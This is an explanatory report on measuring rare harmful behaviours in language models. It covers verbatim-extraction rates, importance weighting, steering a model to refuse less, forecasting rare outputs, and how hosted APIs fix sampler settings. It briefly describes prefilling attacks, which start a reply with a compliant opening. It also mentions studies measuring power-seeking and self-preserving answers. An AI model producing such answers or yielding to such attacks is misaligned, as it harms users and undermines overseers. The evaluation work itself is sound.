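On 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which was part of the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of suffixes from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With enough attempts, the rates rose to a maximum of 9.04% and 16.07%. The greedy test can also overstate what users see. To extract as many suffixes from Pythia 2.8B as greedy decoding does, each with at least a 50% chance, a user needs more than 17 attempts per passage. Raising that chance to 99.9% takes more than 169 attempts.

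The greedy test can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under the probabilistic measure for any number of attempts.

With very many attempts, a model might produce a suffix by luck, without having memorised it. The researchers tested this with spam emails from outside the training data. Within 500,000 attempts, only 0.3% of the unseen suffixes had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron suffixes.

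Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the same measure to 200 books and 14 models, again at temperature 1 and top-k 40. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gives about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and counted a 50-token suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding for 50 tokens, because their probabilities must have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87.

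Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model generated a near-perfect copy of the whole book without random sampling.

These probabilities depend on the assumed sampler, and some settings are worse than temperature 1 with top-k 40. If each token of a 50-token suffix has a raw probability of 0.90 and only one alternative, temperature 0.6 raises the suffix's probability from 0.5% to 28%. Adding top-p 0.95 raises it to 100%, but the same settings reduce the probability of the "Sure" response to zero.

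### Copies that differ by a few tokens

Forced scoring of a text counts only exact matches. It does not count a copy of a novel with one comma missing, because the copy has a different token sequence. There are too many near matches to score them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² texts of 50 tokens differ from a given suffix in at most two positions.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, estimate that sampling would take about 100,000 continuations per passage to measure a total probability of 0.1% reliably. Their beam search takes about as much computation as sampling 20. At each step, it extends 20 partial continuations by each of the 40 tokens that top-k allows, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800. At the last step it keeps all of them, which gives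 up to 800 complete texts with their exact probabilities under the sampler. Adding up the probabilities of the texts within five token edits of the original gives a lower bound on the chance of a near-copy, because these texts are all different and the sampler could produce each one.

The search works well because a probable text must consist mostly of top-ranked tokens. A token that doesn't rank first has a probability of at most 0.5, and 0.5¹⁰ is below 0.001, so a 50-token text with a probability of at least 0.1% can contain at most nine such tokens. The search may still drop a text that starts with improbable tokens and continues with probable ones, so the true risk can be higher than the bound.

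For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact suffix had a probability of 14.3% under Llama 1 13B, and the bound on all near-copies was 71.6%. Greedy decoding missed the exact suffix and produced a near-copy. Results on 10,000 Wikipedia passages for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 were as follows:

| Test | Exact copies | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
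| Probability of at least 0.1% at top-k 40 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Truncation can make an exact-match result particularly misleading. Allowing five edits made another 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* count as extractable from Llama 2 70B. In 1,289 of them, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens ranked below 40th and the sampler excluded it. The sampler still produced near-copies of these suffixes often enough to pass the threshold.

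### Why behaviours are harder than fixed texts

Harmful compliance has no original text to search around. Its probability is a sum over every response the model could give, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes it for any property of a text:

P(behaviour) = sum over all responses x of P(x) × h(x)

where h(x) is 1 if response x shows the behaviour and 0 if not. As with refusals, the sum has far too many terms to calculate, and even a common behaviour can consist entirely of very improbable texts. A 300-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.90 has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so scoring the few answers that a researcher thinks of gives a valid lower bound, but a useless one.

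Evaluators therefore have to sample, but the logits can still help when an evaluator has responses from one sampler and wants the behaviour rate under another, or when the behaviour is too rare to find with ordinary sampling.

### Reweighting responses from another sampler

Importance weighting estimates a rate under one distribution from responses drawn from another. Each response x gets the weight

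w(x) = P_target(x) / P_sampled(x)

and the estimate is the average of w(x) × h(x) over all the sampled responses, including those with h(x) = 0. The three-token response has a weight of 0.30 / 2.16, or about 0.14, for going from the raw distribution to temperature 0.6. Each time it appears in a raw sample, it counts as 0.14 of a response.

We can check the method on the earlier example, where "I'd", "Sure" and "Here" all lead to harmful answers. For simplicity, the weights below cover only these openings.

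| Opening | Expected among 1,000 raw responses | Weight | Expected among 1,000 at temperature 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd" | 270 | 0.71 | 193 |
| "Sure" | 30 | 0.11 | 3.4 |
| "Here" | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The responses were harmful 31% of the time, but reweighting them gives a total of 197 in 1,000, or about 20%, which is the correct rate at temperature 0.6.

The method quickly becomes unreliable for full-length responses because the weight is a product with one factor per token. Suppose every position has two possible tokens with raw probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The factor for temperature 0.6 is then 1.08 for the common token and 0.25 for the rare one. After 100 tokens, a few responses have very large weights and most have weights near zero. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted responses would be as informative is the number of raw responses divided by the average squared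 weight. For 1,000 raw responses, this gives about 300 if they are 20 tokens long and only about 2 if they are 100 tokens long. Changing the temperature from 1 to only 0.9 leaves the equivalent of about 640 responses at 100 tokens. For larger changes in the sampler, generating new responses is better.

### When the sampler has removed tokens

Reweighting fails more seriously if the target distribution keeps tokens that the original sampler removed. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) state in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the sampling distribution must give a nonzero probability to every response the target can produce. Raw responses can be reweighted to match a truncated sampler, with a weight of zero for any response that truncation rules out, but the reverse isn't possible.

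Suppose an evaluator has sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and wants the raw rate of harmful answers. Every sampled response opens with "I", and the 19.6% that continue with "'d" are harmful. Weighting these by the ratio of their raw probability to their sampled probability, 0.27 / 0.196 = 1.38, gives an estimate of 27%. The true rate is 31%. The estimate is four points too low because harmful responses opening with "Sure" or "Here" never appeared in the sample and so could not be reweighted.

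The average weight of all the responses reveals the error, though the harmful responses alone do not. This average should be 1 if the sampler can produce every response that the raw distribution can. Here it is 0.90, which is the raw probability that a response opens with "I". The check is less useful for long responses because their average weight is very noisy.

The same problem affects reinforcement learning when the sampler truncates and the training program does not. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) measured how this mismatch changed a model's entropy during training. Giving each token its exact importance weight left 98% of the effect. The sampler had kept 99% of the probability on average, so the weights were nearly 1, and reweighting cannot restore tokens that were never sampled. The effect almost disappeared when the training program was restricted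 to the tokens the sampler had kept. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also describes this remedy, but its experiments use the simpler one of sampling at temperature 1 with top-p and top-k off. An evaluator who expects to reweight responses later should use these settings too.

### Making rare behaviour common enough to measure

When a behaviour is rare, evaluators can sample from a different model that shows it more often. Angell and colleagues make such a model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the target model's internal activations. In this case, the vector makes the model less likely to refuse. They sample from the steered model and use importance weights to estimate how often the original model would show the behaviour.

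They also found they could limit the problem with long responses by having the steered model write only the opening tokens and the original model write the rest. After the switch, both distributions are identical, so each token contributes a factor of 1 to the weight. Another option is to mix some of the original model's probability into every step, so that no token the original model could pick has zero probability.

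The weighted estimates were tested on five chat models and 313 harmful requests, and compared with plain sampling of 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1.0. They generally matched the plain sampling results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

The 10,000-response runs also show how many requests have a low but nonzero rate of harmful responses. The table gives the share of requests with at least one.

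| Model | Greedy decoding | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judging errors accumulate here too. Even one false alarm per 10,000 harmless responses would put most perfectly safe requests in the last column. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least for its style of refusal, but they could still account for part of each figure.

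A steered model may also concentrate on some harmful responses and neglect others, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns. If steering produces thousands of answers that open with "Sure" but hardly any that open with "I'd", most runs will miss the "I'd" answers and underestimate the rate. An occasional run will include one with a huge weight and overestimate it. The average over many runs is still correct, but an evaluator who does only one run can't rely on that.

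*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. The method starts many responses from the original model and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to become harmful, based partly on the network's internal activity. It then copies responses in small groups and drops some in large ones, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

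Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses open with a refusal and two open with "Sure". The method generates 50 continuations from each group, weighting each refusal by 0.98 / 50 and each "Sure" response by 0.02 / 50, or 0.0004. If ten of the "Sure" responses are harmful, they add 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4 percentage points, to the estimated rate. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. Since the method never needs the ratio of two models' probabilities, it should work equally well with a deployment sampler in place of the raw distribution.

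### Rare outputs across random prompts

All of these rates are for one prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt makes a particular token rank first. Their models use greedy decoding, so the prompt determines the output, and the randomness comes from drawing the prompt.

They used three small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion prompts for each pairing of model and prompt type. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

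Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance weighting to prompts. They search for prompts that favour the target token, sample those more often, and use weights to correct for the oversampling. The other two fit a distribution to the network's outputs or internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolate to its tail. The better of these splits each activity pattern into two parts, assumes that the parts vary independently, and recombines them across patterns, which turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. All the methods beat plain sampling, and importance weighting did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because finding a prompt that triggers the output may be impossible in practice, and extrapolation doesn't require one.

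That ranking depends on how the errors are scored. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, partly because many estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that those probabilities would be unknown in a real application. They also found that importance weighting often returns zero for the rarest tokens. They propose a score that stays finite for zero estimates and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

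The paper's own extrapolation method did better than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, though the two were nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, which is probably the better error for a catastrophic behaviour. Both papers cover only single tokens from very small models under greedy decoding, so they provide little evidence yet about harmful answers sampled from a chat model.

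### From a small test to a large deployment

A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then serve millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of the deployment queries from the test queries. They start with each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the behaviour being tested for. A test query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe in a single response, but that probability still helps predict how bad the worst untested queries might be.

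The forecast transforms each probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumes that among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the fitted line puts the worst query in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

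In the main experiment, a model generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking for instructions. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. Because sampling so many responses would have cost too much, the researchers mostly used forced scoring to calculate the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, or of a revealing keyword within it. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the baseline fits a normal distribution to all of them. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

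| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one occurrence, one response per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row comes from tests of 1,000 queries and covers deployments of up to 500,000. An error of 1.7 means the forecast is off by a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report, however, that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so the method tends to err on the cautious side.

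One fixed sentence doesn't represent all harmful answers well, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment with actual responses. For each of 10,000 queries, they sampled 100 responses, or in some cases 500, from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword for the substance. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. This may be partly because 100 responses can't measure a rate much below 1%, which excludes the tiny probabilities that are hardest to forecast. The keyword count can also include refusals that mention the keyword.

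They got similarly small errors when they forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pick the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a two-option question under different system prompts. They acknowledge that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended use.

The forecasts for dangerous substances assume sampling at temperature 1. A product that uses a lower temperature or truncation would have different elicitation probabilities, and the worst query might be different too. For a fixed sentence, an evaluator with the full logits could recalculate every probability for the deployment sampler and refit the line. For general harmful answers, they would have to sample again with the new settings.

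The method also assumes that deployment queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kind of query changes or when attackers adapt to the model's replies. A mismatch could matter more than the errors in the table, because Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can change a query's rate of harmful answers by several powers of ten.

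## What evaluators of hosted models can set, read and report

Most of the calculations above need the full list of logits and every sampler setting. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators send requests through an API that returns only what the developer chooses. By late 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had stopped letting callers choose the sampler settings for some of their newer models.

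### Which settings the developers still accept

Claude Opus 4.7 launched on 16 April 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. From that model on, Anthropic rejects any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, returning error 400 (invalid request). The rule also covers Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Anthropic recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four breaking changes from Opus 5, none of which restores the settings.

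Google first discouraged developers from changing the temperature and later began ignoring the setting. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, especially in mathematics and reasoning. DeepSeek had recommended about 0.6 for R1 to prevent endless repetition, so advice about one model can be wrong for another. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, and it plans to return an error in future generations if developers set them. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* confirms that the servers ignore all three for that model. For the newer 3.8 Flash, Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* only tells developers to remove them.

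OpenAI's restriction depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still lists settings for temperature, top-p and log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, but warns that support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove these settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", so evaluators can't use the settings with those models. GPT-6.1 Terra does support it but defaults to "medium", so evaluators can read its log-probabilities only in a non-default mode. A table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* shows a similar pattern in the previous generation. It lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p at "none", and notes that reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters.

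For Kimi K2.6, Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* lists top-p as fixed at 0.95, the presence and frequency penalties at 0, and the number of responses per request at 1. The temperature is fixed too, but the table doesn't give its value. Moonshot's earlier K2 models had default temperatures of 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the series, so evaluators can't safely infer K2.6's temperature from them.

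| Model | Result of requesting another temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra, effort "none" | Obeyed |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Obeyed, but Google advises against it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Error |
| GPT-6 Astra | Error |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash | Ignored |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not documented |
| Kimi K2.6 | Not documented |

The documentation for LiteLLM, a program that translates requests between providers' formats, reports the error for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's guide tells developers to remove the parameter but doesn't describe what happens if they leave it in.

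The result can also differ between settings of the same model. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, a custom temperature is ignored, but a custom frequency or presence penalty causes an error. An evaluator who removes the penalties and sees no further error may wrongly assume that the remaining settings work.

### Why an ignored setting is worse than an error

If an API ignores a sampler setting instead of rejecting the request, the evaluator gets a normal response and may report it under a setting that was never applied. A rejection would have alerted the evaluator because it returns no data.

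Evaluators can't control the temperature of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Suppose a team runs the same harmful prompts with temperature set to 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and gets harmful answers 4.8%, 5.3% and 5.0% of the time. The team has repeated the same experiment three times, so the results don't show whether the model's safety is robust to temperature. The similar rates would not look suspicious, because Latif and colleagues found almost no change over the same range for OLMo 3, on an engine where the evaluators did control the temperature.

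A team makes a different mistake when the provider ignores its temperature setting of 0. It collects one response per prompt and calls this greedy decoding, but each response is a random draw from the provider's sampler. In the running example, greedy decoding always produces a refusal, while a draw from the raw distribution is harmful 31% of the time. If another team repeats the test and gets different answers, both teams will probably blame rounding on the server. That guess is natural because Anthropic notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models.

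This also affects comparisons between providers, because a table headed "all models at temperature 0" may contain greedy responses from one provider and randomly sampled ones from another.

An intermediary can hide errors from evaluators. OpenRouter is a company that gives callers access to many developers' models through one interface. Anthropic rejects requests that set a custom temperature for Opus 4.7, but the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, and the temperature has no effect. This is convenient for programmers who want one script to work with many models, but it removes the only warning an evaluator would get that the temperature wasn't applied.

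OpenRouter also ignored a caller's reasoning effort for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, and since then it has passed the value on to Anthropic. An unchanged script that requested "low" effort from the same model in May and July would therefore have tested it at two different levels of effort.

How LiteLLM handles temperature depends on the installed version. Older versions recognised only names starting with "gpt-5" as OpenAI reasoning models, so they passed on the temperature for GPT-6 Astra unchanged and OpenAI rejected the request. A later version treats Astra like the GPT-5 models. An evaluator who upgrades to fix the error needs to check whether LiteLLM still sends the temperature to OpenAI.

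Some services that imitate OpenAI's interface ignore most of its parameters. Parallel's *Important OpenAI Compatibility Limitations* lists temperature, top-p, the random seed, the maximum length, the number of responses and the request for log-probabilities as ignored. Missing log-probabilities are easier to notice than an ignored temperature.

Evaluators can test whether temperature is ignored without the provider's help. They can send a prompt that gets varied answers at the default settings, such as a request to pick a letter at random, 20 times at temperature 0. If the most common letter comes up 60% of the time at the default settings and the temperature setting is ignored, the chance that all 20 answers match is about 1 in 27,000. If the setting is applied, nearly all of them should match, with occasional differences due to rounding. The same test works for a top-p of 0.01. The test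 should go through the same intermediary, with the same software version, as the evaluation itself.

From version 1.0, Anthropic's Python library doesn't define the three parameters, so a script that sets one fails before it sends a request. Most of Anthropic's libraries for other languages still define them to support older models, so a caller using one of those libraries finds out about the mistake only when the server returns an error.

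### What an outsider can still measure

Anyone with API access can still measure a behaviour rate under the provider's sampler, and the upper bounds for clean runs apply as before. In one respect this measurement is better than the same test on an open-weight model, whose users can change the settings. Callers of Opus 5 through Anthropic's API cannot raise the temperature to 1.3, so a test at the fixed settings covers every sampler available to them.

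Rare behaviours are much harder to measure, because the shortcuts that use importance weights need log-probabilities. Outsiders also cannot calculate the probability that a model reproduces a particular passage from a book, and can only estimate it by sampling outputs and counting how often the passage appears.

When OpenAI returns log-probabilities, evaluators should check whether they were computed before or after the sampler's changes. The earlier check used a top-k of 1, which OpenAI's interface doesn't offer. A top-p of 0.01 works almost as well, because it keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is above 0.01.

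OpenAI's reference page also describes a setting called logit_bias, which adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token before sampling. Where a model accepts it, evaluators can use it to estimate a small first-token probability from text alone. At temperature 1 with no truncation, adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(b), so

p / (1 − p) = [r / (1 − r)] × exp(−b)

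where r is the share of responses that open with the token when the bias is on, and p is its raw probability. Suppose "Sure" opens 15 of 1,000 responses with a bias of 5. Its odds are 15/985, or 0.0152, and dividing by exp(5), which is 148, gives a raw probability of about one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have found roughly one such response in 10,000. The estimate is wrong if the provider applies a temperature or truncation that the evaluator doesn't know about, and it covers only the opening token.

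Some hosted models also no longer allow prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the reply and the model continues. The answer stems described earlier require prefilling, as do attacks that start the reply with a compliant opening. Anthropic has rejected prefilled replies since Opus 4.6, and Google has done so since Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. A success rate for prefilling attacks on an open model therefore doesn't apply to these APIs.

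A hosted response may also come from more than one model. Anthropic runs separate safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology alongside Opus 5.5. When a request is declined, the API marks the response as a refusal and names the policy area. A caller can turn on a fallback that sends declined requests to another model.

Suppose an evaluator sends 100 harmful requests. The classifiers stop 60, and the other 40 get an ordinary reply from the model, which refuses 30 in its own words and answers 10. The product refused 90% of all the requests, while the model refused in its own words 75% of the 40, which may have been less obviously harmful. With the fallback on, another model would answer or refuse the 60, and the total would no longer describe Opus 5.5. An evaluator comparing such a product with an open-weight model should count the classifiers' marked refusals separately, because the open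 model usually runs without a classifier.

The developer has the weights, so it can read every logit, decode greedily, score fixed texts and switch the classifiers off. Outsiders can check a developer's claim about a behaviour rate at the default settings, but they need special access from the developer to check a claim based on logits.

### A new default for the same model

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors, according to its release notes. This did not change the models' weights.

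This small change affects the rare openings that safety evaluators look for. If a harmful opening has a raw probability of 0.5% and a refusal has the other 99.5%, a top-p of 0.999 keeps both, and the harmful opening appears about five times in 1,000 responses at temperature 1. A top-p of 0.99 removes it. An evaluator who ran the same test in April and June would have seen harmful responses fall from about five to none and might have credited better safety training.

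The new setting can also affect a long response at many points. If the tokens it removed together had a 0.5% chance of being drawn at each step, about 78% of 300-token responses would have contained at least one of them under the old setting. Most would have been harmless variations in wording.

In 2025 a caller could undo the change by setting top-p back to 0.999. Callers of Opus 4.7 and later models can't set a non-default value, so they couldn't undo a similar change and might not know about it unless Anthropic announced it.

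Anthropic's API and its Console, a website for trying out prompts, also had different default temperatures until February 2025. The API used 1, while new prompts in the Console started at 0. A tester typing the running example into the Console would have seen only refusals, while a customer's program using the API's default would have received many harmful answers. Anthropic changed the Console's default to 1 but left existing saved prompts unchanged.

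For recent models, the reasoning setting may matter more than these small sampler changes. The table shows the results of sending the same bare request to three Claude models.

| Model | Reasoning when the request doesn't mention it |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | On, at "high" effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Always on, at "medium" effort |

A team that changes only the model's name therefore changes the amount of reasoning too, and can't tell which of the two caused a difference in refusals. Setting the effort explicitly only partly solves this, because Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, according to Anthropic. The length limit also includes the reasoning, so a limit that suited Opus 4.8 may cut off an Opus 5 response before the part a judge needs to see.

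OpenAI's reference page describes a system_fingerprint in the response, which callers can use to monitor changes to the servers. OpenAI has deprecated the random seed, which was meant to make sampling repeatable but never guaranteed it.

### System cards, and comparisons with open models

Since callers can't choose or see the sampler settings for many hosted models, the developer's system card is the natural place to publish them. When reporting a safety result for Opus 5.5, the developer should give the temperature, top-p and effort level, and state whether the classifiers were running. A result measured at "high" effort doesn't describe what the many callers who leave the setting at "medium" will get. A test with the classifiers off measures the model more than the product. Tests with the classifiers on and off are both useful, but readers can't check a result without knowing which was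 run. The effort level is just as important for GPT-6 Astra, because every request involves some reasoning.

Sampler settings also limit what a study can conclude from comparing hosted models with open ones. Suppose a refusal study runs open-weight models at their recommended settings and hosted models at temperature 0. This is easy to defend, because the recommended settings show what users of the open models would see, and greedy decoding makes the hosted results look reproducible.

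*Mood Matters* tries each request ten times and counts the attack as successful if any attempt works. If the study does the same, the open models are at a large disadvantage. In the running example, about 20% of responses are harmful at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Attacks on the same model never succeed with greedy decoding, so the study would report a gap of 89 percentage points between two copies of one model.

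Effects measured within each model are more trustworthy, because the sampler stays the same before and after the change. If rewording a request makes a hosted model comply under greedy decoding, the rewording has changed that model's most probable response. But the sizes of these effects can't be compared across the two groups. Suppose a rewording raises the raw probability of "'d" after "I" from 0.1 to 0.4. With the open models' settings, the harmful share rises from zero to about 34%. Under greedy decoding it stays at zero, because "can't" still ranks first.

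The study could therefore show which kinds of rewording work best on each model, but not that hosted models refuse more reliably than open ones. To compare refusal reliability, the researchers would need to sample the same number of responses per request from every model at its ordinary settings. They could also run the open models greedily as a check on the hosted greedy results. All of this assumes that the hosted services applied the requested temperature of 0, which the newest services would not do.

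### What to write in the methods section

An evaluation report needs at least the five fields below. The entries are examples for an open-weight model and a hosted one.

| Field | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler values and who set them | Temperature 1.0 and top-k off, set in the request; top-p 0.95 from the generation config | Provider's defaults; temperature and top-p can't be changed and their values are unpublished |
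| Engine or service, and version | vLLM 0.18.1, with the exact revision of the weights | Developer's API without an intermediary, with the full model name and the dates of the test |
| Readout mode | Raw log-probabilities, first token | None, text only |
| Samples per prompt | 100, with the random seeds | 100, each from a separate request |
| Reasoning setting | Off | "Medium" effort, the default, with a limit of 64,000 tokens |

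The evaluator should list every sampler setting, including those switched off, because open-weight engines fill in missing values from several places. For a hosted model, the most important detail is who set each value. "Temperature 1.0" could mean that the evaluator requested it and checked that it worked, that the provider documents it as the default, or that the evaluator requested it and the provider ignored it.

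If the requests went through an intermediary, the report should name it and give the version of any software the evaluator installed. It should also mention any fallback to another model, and count refusals by a classifier separately from refusals written by the model. If a provider doesn't publish a value, the report should list it as "unknown", because readers will use a guess such as 1.0 in their own calculations.
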